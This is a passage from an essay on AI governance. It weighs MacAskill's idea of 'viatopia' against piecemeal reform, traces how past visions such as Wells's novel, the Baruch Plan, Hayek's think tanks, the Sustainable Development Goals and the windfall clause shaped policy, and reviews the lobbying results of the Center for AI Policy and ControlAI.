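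The other attitude is what the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopianism" and Karl Popper, decades earlier, called "piecemeal engineering". Its supporters find the most urgent problems and solve them one by one, without a view of where society should end up. MacAskill compares this to a climber who always takes the next step uphill, which is the safer side of Gaus's choice. He sees much merit in it, but thinks superintelligence will bring too many huge problems at once, and that reformers will need some way to rank them. Reformers might also take short-term gains at the expense of the long term.

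Viatopia could take the form of a "long reflection", an idea MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from calamity, then debate what the most flourishing society would be before committing to one. MacAskill now thinks the reflection need not last long, since superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly. A reader of the newsletter proposed that the reflection never end, so that society would not give up its options for a vision that only seemed grand.

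Another possible form is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals and anyone may leave. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines how open the borders between such communities should be. One culture may absorb all the others if the borders are too open, and people may be trapped in a bad community if they are closed. This gives designers a definite problem to work on, though it doesn't tell them how open to make the borders.

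### Who should hold power

MacAskill's later work is more specific. According to his Forethought author page (*William MacAskill*), he followed the essay within three weeks with a series on an international project to develop AGI. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against making reducing existential risk the overwhelming priority. MacAskill and Assadi say people can also affect the long-term future through the values, institutions and distributions of power that become locked in.

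In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill says a central question for viatopia is how widely to distribute power. Some people who worry about extinction would accept one very powerful actor who could guide everyone through the danger. He disagrees, because any single actor probably has mistaken moral views, and a ruler without equals has little reason to reconsider them. If he is right, someone choosing among the theories of victory has a reason to reject an AI leviathan under one ruler, even if it is as safe as the alternatives.

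He also prefers a coalition of democracies to an American project, because one democracy might become authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. If five countries each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 100,000. But the chance of at least one doing so would be 41 per cent, so the coalition is safer only if a single member can't seize the project. The risks also may not be independent, because the same technology could help would-be dictators in all five countries.

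MacAskill's model for how to make decisions is the American Constitutional Convention, which he thinks locked in a process of deliberation and experiment instead of an outcome. The distinction between process and outcome is less clear than he suggests, because the original Constitution also protected the slave trade until 1808, and its rules about who could take part in deliberation affected the results.

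### Markets as an alternative

One commenter on the essay thought markets might already be the best route to viatopia. Governments would tax activities that harm others and prevent any company from monopolising superintelligence, and a good future would emerge without anyone designing it. The work would then be to make antitrust law and taxes robust to superintelligence, which is difficult but well defined.

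Another commenter replied that the theorems behind this proposal are weaker than people think. The first is that ideal markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion could meet that condition. The second is that markets can reach any such outcome, including the best, but only after the right transfers of wealth, which might be enormous. The first commenter agreed that redistribution was important and suggested that existing political institutions might be able to provide it.

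This version is more useful to a competition regulator than MacAskill's list, because she can learn from it what to work on. Its weakness is that superintelligence may undermine the conditions that markets need. If machines replace most labour, people without capital will have little to spend unless the transfers reach them. A super-persuader could also get customers to accept deals that harm them. A government that followed the market route would still have to decide how much to redistribute and which kinds of persuasion to forbid.

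### Where a viatopian and a piecemeal reformer would differ

The same commenter pointed out that piecemeal reformers already pursue wealth, knowledge and safety, and asked for examples where the two approaches recommend different actions. MacAskill's essay suggests one example, the choice between accelerating AI for the sake of cures and abundance and slowing it down to invest in wisdom, security and coordination.

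Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving. But on MacAskill's list, abundance and technology are reasons to move fast, while low risk and careful reflection are reasons to delay. Power might also end up with less careful countries if only the more careful ones slowed down. A piecemeal reformer can support a pause too, since possible extinction is as urgent a problem as any disease.

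To see how the two reformers differ, suppose both speeds are equally safe, but going faster would bring cures two years earlier, save 20 million lives, and leave one company so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. A reformer who dealt only with present problems would choose speed and confront the company later. A viatopian would worry that it would be too late by then. She would still have to decide how many lives today a better-placed society is worth, and the definition of viatopia doesn't specify this. The woman of eighty and the foundation could both fully understand the idea and give different answers.

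A thoughtful piecemeal reformer might also object to the company. Popper favoured small reforms partly because people can correct small mistakes, and they couldn't correct a permanent monopoly. The two views differ more clearly over a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. Someone who wants to remove the danger of extinction has a reason to support one. A viatopian could support a long pause but would resist making it permanent, because that would rule out many futures before anyone had considered them properly. She would accept some extra risk that a later government would end the pause too soon.

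This difference might matter little in Congress, since a later Congress could repeal the incident-reporting law, but it could decide whether a diplomat negotiating a treaty asks for a review after twenty years. Viatopia can therefore guide action without a picture of the final society. It is most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse and adds little to ones like passing that law.

Charbel Raphael, another commenter, would combine the approaches by running local experiments with positive visions, setting aside a budget for urgent problems, and using viatopia as a shared culture. His draft principles for organisations building superintelligence include avoiding irreversible lock-in and preventing dangerous concentrations of power. An official could check a bill against these principles more easily than against the expected value of the future, though she would have to decide how much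 concentration of power is dangerous.

Even a clear intermediate goal may be unachievable. A diplomat who wants the review clause, for example, still has to persuade the other delegations to accept it. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that MacAskill regards doubts about tractability, or how much difference extra effort would make, as the strongest argument against trying to improve the future beyond ensuring survival.

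## How past visions did and did not become policy

MacAskill's doubt about tractability depends partly on history. Gillis's defence of ideals does too, because a positive objective can't guide policy unless somebody in office takes it up. Finding a writer who described a policy long before a government adopted it is easy but proves little. We also need to know what the writer contributed, who took the idea to people with power, and what those people would probably have done without it, which is always partly a guess.

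### Atomic bombs

In *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913, countries destroy one another's cities with atomic bombs, and the survivors set up a world government. The physicist Leo Szilard took both the warning and the ideal seriously. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, describes Wells's later idea of an "Open Conspiracy", in which scientifically minded industrialists and financiers would openly work towards a world republic. Szilard used the phrase on and off for the rest of his life.

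The warning in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* had the more definite effect. In 1933 Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. He applied for a patent the next year but tried to keep it secret. Wikiwand's encyclopedia article on the novel quotes him explaining that he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean.

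Other accounts complicate the story. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, credits Szilard with the idea more than five years before anyone discovered fission, but adds that the exact timing is disputed and that nobody took him seriously. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Szilard at first thought only about generating power. Accounts also differ about his 1929 meeting with Wells. According to the encyclopedia, Wells urged him to look for new sources of energy. Rhodes writes that Szilard went to bid for the Central European rights to Wells's books, and that nothing came of the meeting straight away.

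In 1939 Szilard helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. So the first policy that Wells may have influenced was an American project to build one, which was not what he had hoped for. The project might have gone ahead without Szilard, since it became a full-scale effort only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

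The plan for international control came later, mostly from other people. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, asked a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal to draft one. The group included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, but not Szilard. They concluded that inspectors couldn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons while each country ran its own uranium industry. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, after which the United States would give up its bombs. Any national uranium mine would then be a warning sign in itself, and no one would have to prove what the uranium was for.

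Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report cites Wellerstein's view that the report's philosophy came largely from Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer had learned much from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had been urging Roosevelt and Churchill since 1944 to discuss the bomb with the Soviet Union. If Wells had never written his novel, somebody would probably still have proposed international control by 1946. Once the bomb had made the problem urgent, the advisers added a workable scheme, which they wrote in about two months.

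Dafoe thinks the report needed the technical brilliance of Oppenheimer and of Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, almost scuttled it. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch "distorted and poorly advocated" it. The original plan relied on openness and cooperation, but Baruch insisted on swift punishment for violators that neither the Soviet Union nor anyone else could veto.

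Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Moscow saw the offer as intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually disarm. The two sides haggled until 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. The UN's atomic commission ended in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority Baruch had proposed.

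A better advocate might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, before the Americans made any proposals, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may endorse a plan because it expects a rival to reject it. If that happened with the Baruch Plan, official support for it is poor evidence that the world came close to adopting it. The ideal of international control changed what the United States proposed, but there is little sign that it slowed the arms race.

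### Hayek's division of labour

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that socialists had gained influence by being utopian, and that opponents of socialism like him should learn from them. *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949) argues that theorists invent a doctrine and "secondhand dealers in ideas" spread it to the public. These dealers include journalists, teachers, ministers and novelists, as well as scientists and doctors, whom people trust on subjects outside their own fields. In Hayek's account, dealers need to hear new ideas early and talk to many people, but they needn't be original or especially intelligent.

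Hayek argues that socialism has never started as a working-class movement. Socialist ideals governed the thinking of the more active intellectuals in Germany by the end of the nineteenth century, and in England and France by about the First World War. He claims that this happened in each country many years before socialism decisively influenced politics. He considers a doctrine's wider acceptance "almost automatic and irresistible" once intellectuals have accepted it.

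He also argues that the dealers prefer large ideas because they know little about any particular issue, so they judge a proposal by how well it fits their general picture of the world. Vaguer ideas may therefore spread more widely. The version of an ideal that reaches millions of people may no longer contain the part that would have helped a legislator choose between two bills.

A vision can also influence policy without being adopted. If moderates assume that the truth lies halfway between two positions, proposing a much more radical policy makes a fairly radical one look reasonable. Hayek thought that socialists had benefited from this for decades, because only they offered a picture of a future society and everyone else proposed compromises with it.

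Hayek thought his own side, liberals in the sense of supporters of free markets and limited government, had no such picture because they had easier access to people in power and had to seem practical to keep it. Time spent on long-run speculation reduced the good they could do immediately, and it might also make officials think them unsound. Hayek wanted some liberals to accept these drawbacks and construct a "liberal Utopia", while leaving practical compromises to politicians. If he is right, ideal theory and policymaker engagement compete for people's time, and doing one can also make a person less effective at the other.

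The essay's evidence is mostly that intellectuals changed their minds first and governments followed. But industrialisation and the spread of the vote could have caused both changes. Hayek's own experience also suggests that a popular book needn't change policy soon. *The Road to Serfdom*, his attack on economic planning, sold so fast in the United States that its publisher reprinted it three times in three weeks. The Book-of-the-Month Club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version, according to the Dallas Fed (1999). Yet in 1945 British voters elected a Labour government that wanted to carry out many of the policies he condemned. The comparison is loose, since most of those copies went to Americans.

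Hayek had already begun to build the institutions that his essay called for. In 1947 he invited about forty economists, philosophers and others to a meeting in Switzerland, where they founded the Mont Pelerin Society to discuss the principles of a free society. The society didn't campaign for particular laws. In Britain, the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), which the businessman Antony Fisher set up in 1955, did most of the popularising of these ideas. By Fisher's account, he had read the condensed *Road to Serfdom* and gone to see Hayek about entering politics, and Hayek told him to found a research institute instead. The IEA published short, readable pamphlets by economists for journalists, academics and students. It also reprinted Hayek's essay in its 2005 edition of *The Road to Serfdom*.

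The split between theorists and popularisers was therefore deliberate. People who had read the pamphlets did reach power. Keith Joseph, an enthusiastic reader, was one of Margaret Thatcher's closest advisers. After Thatcher became prime minister in 1979, her government abolished controls on moving money abroad, cut income tax and set targets for the growth of the money supply. Milton Friedman, a founding member of the Mont Pelerin Society, had long advocated such targets. In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1994), a history of the British think tanks, Richard Cockett gives the think tanks much of the credit for these policies.

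Other historians doubt that the ideas had so much effect. Daniel Stedman Jones, in *Masters of the Universe* (2012), argues that the ideas' success was not inevitable and depended on the economic crises of the 1970s and on left-wing governments that had already accepted the need for new policies. The order of events supports him. A Labour chancellor, Denis Healey, adopted targets for the money supply in 1976, three years before Thatcher took office, while negotiating a loan from the International Monetary Fund. New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, liberalised the country's economy very quickly. Thinkers connected with Mont Pelerin may have influenced New Zealand too, but a British think tank can't have been essential there.

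British inflation passed 20 per cent in 1975, and any government would have had to respond, but there was more than one way to do so. In 1976 the Labour minister Tony Benn urged the cabinet to restrict imports instead of cutting spending, and he lost. The free-market economists probably made his opponents' case easier to state and defend, but the lenders may well have mattered more because they could refuse to lend. Without Hayek and the IEA, Britain would probably still have moved towards markets in the 1980s, but perhaps later and with fewer ready-made proposals.

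### What a crisis does to an idea

Friedman gave the best-known account of how ideas like his succeed. In the 1982 preface to his book *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change. When a crisis comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until those that had been politically impossible became inevitable.

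Friedman's claim explains why someone might reasonably work for decades on a proposal that no government wants, but it is hard to test. If a crisis comes and the government ignores the proposal, a supporter of the claim can say that the crisis wasn't severe enough. Friedman was also describing his own success, so his evidence leaves out proposals that failed.

The political scientist John Kingdon studied the process more systematically in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Over four years, he repeatedly interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. He distinguished three streams that run mostly separately. In the first, officials notice problems, such as a fatal accident or rising costs. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years and without a particular problem in mind. In the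 third, elections replace the people in charge and the public mood shifts. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a political change gives people a chance to act. A "policy entrepreneur" then has to connect a proposal to the problem and to what politicians want before the window closes.

Suppose a researcher drafts rules for who may halt an AI company's training runs, but few legislators read them. Then an AI system causes a serious accident just after an election, and an adviser who knows the draft shows it to the new minister. On Kingdon's account, the draft, the accident, the election and the adviser all contribute to the resulting law. It would be a mistake to credit the researcher with the law, but without the draft, the adviser might have had nothing to show the minister.

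Kingdon found that proposals were more likely to succeed if specialists thought they would work, if they fitted common values, and if their supporters had anticipated objections about money and politics. These criteria favour the kind of ideal governance Dafoe asked for over a picture of a distant society. Kingdon was also sceptical about tracing an idea to its source, because a researcher can usually keep finding someone who proposed it earlier. He thought it more useful to ask why people became receptive to it.

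BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes a similar lesson from the atomic case. Governments may take seriously a proposal that would otherwise look naive if a technology is extremely disruptive and international politics already seems to be in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946, and the proposal did become official American policy. It still failed because the Soviet government was not as receptive as the American government. The collection also warns that other technologies may not cause a visible disaster before they need to be governed. In that case, governments might not consider a ready proposal until it is too late.

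### Goals that every government accepted

In 2015 the United Nations adopted seventeen Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, such as ending poverty and reducing inequality, and divided them into 169 narrower targets. This is the largest attempt so far to set positive objectives. Governments negotiated the goals themselves, so supporters didn't have to win them over. If the main obstacle to achieving goals were agreeing on them, these should have changed a great deal.

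In a 2022 review, 61 scholars assessed whether the UN Sustainable Development Goals had affected politics. They considered more than 3,000 studies from 2016 to April 2021 and looked for three kinds of effect. A discursive effect is a change in how people talk about policy, a normative effect is a change in laws or policies, and an institutional effect is a new or reorganised body, such as a committee or department. The scholars would call the impact transformative only if all three appeared throughout a political system. They looked for these effects in global governance, domestic politics, policy coordination, the inclusion of poor people and countries, and environmental protection.

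Research on the UN Sustainable Development Goals found that they had mostly changed how governments talked. At least 176 countries have presented voluntary reviews of their progress, and some have created units to coordinate the work. But governments tended to pick the goals that matched what they already wanted to do, and there was little evidence that they had redirected funding. Paraguay adopted its development plan a year before the goals and never merged the two. South Africa adopted an energy plan four years after the goals that still expected coal to supply 59 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030. The clearest exceptions were some cities, and campaigners who used the goals to hold governments to account.

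The review had to rely on the original researchers' judgements about causes, and many of them simply attributed changes after 2015 to the goals. That would tend to exaggerate the goals' influence, so the finding that they had little influence is more credible than a finding of great success would have been. But six years is a short time, and a similar review of free-market ideas six years after Hayek's essay would have found almost no effect on British policy.

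Later evidence supports the same conclusion. CORDIS's *Global Governance through Goals?*, the European Commission's summary of a research project that ran until the end of 2024, reports "only limited steering effects so far". The researchers mapped the connections among 276 international organisations and examined policy documents from more than 159. Many organisations cited the goals to justify what they were already doing. The project overlaps with the 2022 review, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. *Is goal setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance* introduces a more favourable collection of articles, which finds that the goals have begun to become established in institutions, though much more in some places than others.

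The results are also disappointing. *How is the world doing on the SDGs?* compares rates of progress before and after 2015 on twenty indicators. Progress sped up on three (new HIV infections, access to HIV treatment and access to electricity), did not change on eight, and slowed on nine. In 2026 the United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push* counted 36 per cent of the 139 targets with trend data as on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent as moving too slowly, and 15 per cent as worse than in 2015. The pandemic and several wars happened in the meantime, so the goals might have prevented even worse results, but these figures can't show whether they did.

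An earlier set of targets, the Millennium Development Goals, has a better record. The list was shorter and aimed mainly to reduce poverty and disease in poor countries by 2015. Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* estimates that faster progress saved between 20.9 million and 30.3 million more lives than earlier trends would have. Most of the gap comes from child deaths. Faster progress saved 18.7 million children if the baseline is the trend from 1990 to 2000, but 9.7 million if it is the trend from 1996 to 2001. Even with good statistics, the choice of baseline can nearly double the estimated effect.

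Brookings leaves open why progress sped up. Fewer deaths from HIV account for about 7.7 million of the lives saved, and in those years drug prices fell sharply and the United States began paying for treatment on a huge scale. The goals may have helped campaigners ask for that money, but it might have come anyway. A short list is probably easier to act on than 169 targets because it leaves governments less room to choose the convenient ones, but comparing two sets of goals from different decades can't establish this.

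### From a common good principle to AI wealth funds

The path from vision to policy is much shorter in AI, and its early steps are easy to check. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In the same discussion, he suggested that a company could honour the principle by adopting a windfall clause.

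*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, including Dafoe, turned the suggestion into a detailed proposal. They measured a company's profits against world output, and examined whether the promise would be legal and why a company might make it. They worked at or with the institute Bostrom directed, so the link to him is clear here too. Within research, then, a vision did lead to a proposal specific enough for a company's lawyers to discuss.

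The links to company policy are weaker. Sam Altman publicly recommended Bostrom's book in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI with the stated aim of benefiting humanity as a whole. In 2019 the company capped its investors' returns, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, an arrangement that resembles a windfall clause. Altman's reading makes an influence plausible but doesn't establish it, because a non-profit that needed investors would have had its own reasons to limit their returns. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025, after the cap had become inconvenient, so any influence the vision had on this policy didn't last.

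The windfall clause may have influenced the public wealth funds that people proposed in 2025 and 2026, but this is a conjecture. Such a fund would hold shares in AI companies or invest the taxes they pay, and use the returns for the public. Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI among the policy ideas it published in October 2025. Both the funds and the clause would spread the gains from AI, but that similarity is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would be a drafter who cited the clause, or a record of its supporters advising the drafters.

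These funds also have more obvious models. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982, and Norway invests its oil wealth for the whole country. Anyone who expected AI to make a few companies very rich could have thought of copying them without reading Bostrom, so something like the recent proposals would probably exist anyway.

The common good principle may have helped inspire national funds, but they leave out its most distinctive feature, the idea of sharing with everyone on Earth. That idea might not exist without the principle. If a fund received $100 billion a year from American AI companies, it could pay each of 340 million Americans about $290, or each of eight billion people $12.50. An elected government has an obvious reason to prefer paying only Americans.

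### Stories about AI and the laws they resemble

Visions might also influence policy less directly, by changing which problems officials consider urgent. Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev look for this kind of influence in *The Stories We Govern By*. They compare the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 warning about extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants affected communities to decide what to build and to be free to refuse. For each text, they ask what future it describes, whose interests count, what role technology plays and how much people can still change.

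They then find similar assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which they connect with the view that larger systems are more dangerous. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced this approach with an order on removing barriers to American leadership, which sounds much more like Andreessen.

The dates limit what the comparison can show. A text from 2025 can't have influenced an order from 2023, although its ideas are much older. More importantly, Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge not knowing whether the stories reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they recommend interviews to find out. The American example also fits Kingdon's account better than it fits persuasion, because both visions were available before and after the 2024 election, while the people in charge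 changed.

Other research comes closer to explaining how visions shape policy. Bareis and Katzenbach compared national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four treated AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argue that such visions become hard to abandon because governments want returns on the money they have invested and have to keep the promises they have made. A vision could then shape policy long after people stopped finding it convincing. Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. Each response has a date and a named sender, so a researcher could compare the responses with the draft and the final law to see whose suggestions match the changes, though legislators might have made some of those changes unprompted.

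### The visions nobody studies

These cases share a selection problem. Historians write about Wells because atomic bombs came to exist, and about Hayek because Thatcher won. Far fewer people study the visions that had no effect. Edward Bellamy's best-selling novel *Looking Backward* (1888) described a future America in which the government runs all industry. Its readers founded clubs across the country to bring that future about, but most of the clubs disappeared within a few years. An estimate of how often utopian books change policy would have to include Bellamy as well as Hayek, along with the many utopian writers almost nobody read.

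A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 200 people each publish a vision of a better society, and governments eventually adopt ten of them, a success rate of 5 per cent. If historians study all ten successes but only five of the failures, two-thirds of the visions they study will have succeeded.

The ten successes may not show influence either. Even if governments had chosen those policies for unrelated reasons, each would still have an earlier writer who appeared to have inspired it, because 200 people had described so many different futures. Detailed tracing, such as finding that a minister read a particular pamphlet, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because ministers read many pamphlets and remember the ones they agreed with.

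Failed visions do sometimes get attention. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the plan's failure as a source of lessons for the arms-control talks of the 1970s. But the plan had been the official policy of the world's most powerful country, so it had already succeeded far more than most visions do. The Sustainable Development Goals are a fairer test in one respect, since researchers began to follow them before anyone knew whether they would work. But governments had already agreed to them, which is the hardest stage for most proposals, and their effects were still small.

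A better study would choose its visions before knowing the outcome and follow all of them. The 144 entries to the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding competition would make a reasonable sample. Researchers could list the institutions that each team proposed in 2022, check every few years which of them exist, and ask the officials responsible where they got the idea. They would also need a comparison, perhaps with institutions that no team proposed. Probably few of the entries would have influenced anything, but a single influential entry might still justify the prize money, depending on what it changed.

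## What direct work with policymakers achieves

Few past visions led to laws, and it is hard to show that any did so alone. This helps the sceptic only if direct work with policymakers does more good than writing further ideal theories, which is premise 3 of the objection. This work, also called policymaker engagement, includes briefing legislators, drafting bills for them and organising voters to write to them. Two organisations that lobby for AI safety laws have published figures on their own work, and social scientists have run experiments on similar work in other fields.

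### Three researchers for every advocate

The most detailed argument for moving people from research to advocacy is *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of posts by Jason Green-Lowe on the forum LessWrong. Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which pressed the US Congress for binding safety rules until it ran out of money in 2025. He estimates that the United States has about three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and thinks advocates should outnumber researchers.

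He based the estimate on job titles listed on organisations' websites. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations associates as advocates. He split managers' time between the two and left out civil servants, technical researchers and most professors. This gave him the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. Some researchers also talk to policymakers, but he calculates that even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on this and did it half as well as professional advocates, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

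The count is rough because Green-Lowe made quick judgements about who belonged on the list, which he shares only on request. A policy analyst who spent most of her week helping congressional staff would count as a researcher. He also left out his own ten colleagues, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also had an interest in the result, since the first post in the series was partly a fundraiser for his organisation. But the errors would have to be very large to put advocates in the majority.

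Green-Lowe argues that governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. A building site with a thousand carpenters can use a full-time surveyor, but two people building a house can't spare one of themselves to survey full-time. He also ranks work by how far it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators change them directly, advocates are one step away, and people who draft laws or treaties are two. Commenting on an existing proposal is three steps away, and theorising without a particular proposal in mind is four.

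On this scale, a description of a society in which machines do all the work would be at least four steps from any change in the law. A draft treaty for an international AI agency would be only two steps away, although both count as ideal governance. Green-Lowe's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the positive visions than to the institutional designs that Dafoe asked for.

He writes the value of the field's work as roughly *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of its ideas and *P* is the power of its advocacy. If *P* is near zero, good ideas achieve almost nothing. The formula also implies that skilled advocates achieve nothing if their ideas are worthless, so he has to show that the ideas are already good enough.

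He tries to do this in the fourth post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. He wants companies to have to consult an outside party, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before they release a model that cost a billion dollars. He estimates that the policies his organisation championed would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He compares this with a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, and a much smaller chance would be enough. At the same value per life, the expected benefits would match the costs if the rules had about a one-in-a-million chance each year of preventing such a catastrophe.

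That is a strong argument for passing some law rather than none, but it helps much less in choosing between laws, because with stakes this high almost any safety rule passes the test. Green-Lowe thinks people worry too much about the choice, since a bill's chances depend more on the news and on the force of its supporters than on its exact quality. But how much good a law does once it has passed is a separate question. *Best practices already exist*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, gives a partial answer, which is that rules on testing and incident reports would produce the data needed to find out whether stronger rules are necessary. A mediocre law could then at least help lawmakers write a better one.

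Readers of the fourth post raised several objections. One thought that earlier advocacy had backfired, because Republicans had been fairly neutral on the subject until the Biden administration began to adopt advocates' technocratic proposals, and then turned against it. Green-Lowe replied that Republican opposition was shallower than this suggested, and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. Another reader expected investment to move to countries with lighter rules. A third pointed out that researchers and advocates have different talents and can't easily swap jobs. He had technical researchers in mind, and withdrew his objection when Green-Lowe explained that he wanted to reassign only governance researchers.

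Green-Lowe also answers the writer Anton Leicht, who worries that a failed bill can make later ones harder to pass. The example was California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Later events support Green-Lowe. Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December. But SB 53 also follows many recommendations from a report that Newsom requested from a group of academics after the veto. Advocates drafted and promoted the law, and researchers gave the governor reasons to sign it, so both sides of the dispute can cite it as evidence.

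The Center for AI Policy had fewer clear results. By its own count, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. Those edits matter only if the bills pass, and most bills in Congress don't. One former employee later wrote that they didn't really know whether the work had made a difference.

### ControlAI's briefings

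ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, also works mainly by meeting legislators. The figures on its results come from the organisation or its allies. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Miotti also credits the organisation with prompting two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament.

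*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) gives more detail on Britain. The post was co-written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. By May 2026, about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians (93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures) had signed ControlAI's statement. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but doesn't specify what the regulation should require.

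About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate is high, but it covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. To learn more, ControlAI could brief legislators in random order, since it can't brief them all at once, and compare what the first hundred said and did about AI with what the next hundred said and did while they were still waiting.

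Meetings seem to work much better than emails. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas it took about two meetings to get one. ControlAI reports that citizens have sent elected officials more than 195,000 messages with its help. At the British rate, those messages might win no more than 200 supporters.

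The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI won about 94 a year, on a subject that few politicians had heard of. But signatures are only a means to changing policy, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask better shows what a campaign can achieve. It launched in 2005, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion supporting it, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

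The bigger difficulty is that most of the people ControlAI met were not ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The British government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so a hundred sympathetic backbenchers can easily fail to get a bill debated properly.

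### From signatures to legislation

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. Eleven other MPs backed it. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed a similar last-resort measure in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

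In September Sobel went further and introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, circumvent or otherwise defeat the human authorities responsible. The bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that developers could use to build such a system.

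More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government said the bill wasn't the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills that individual MPs introduce without government support rarely become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, and the government had also rejected a kill switch.

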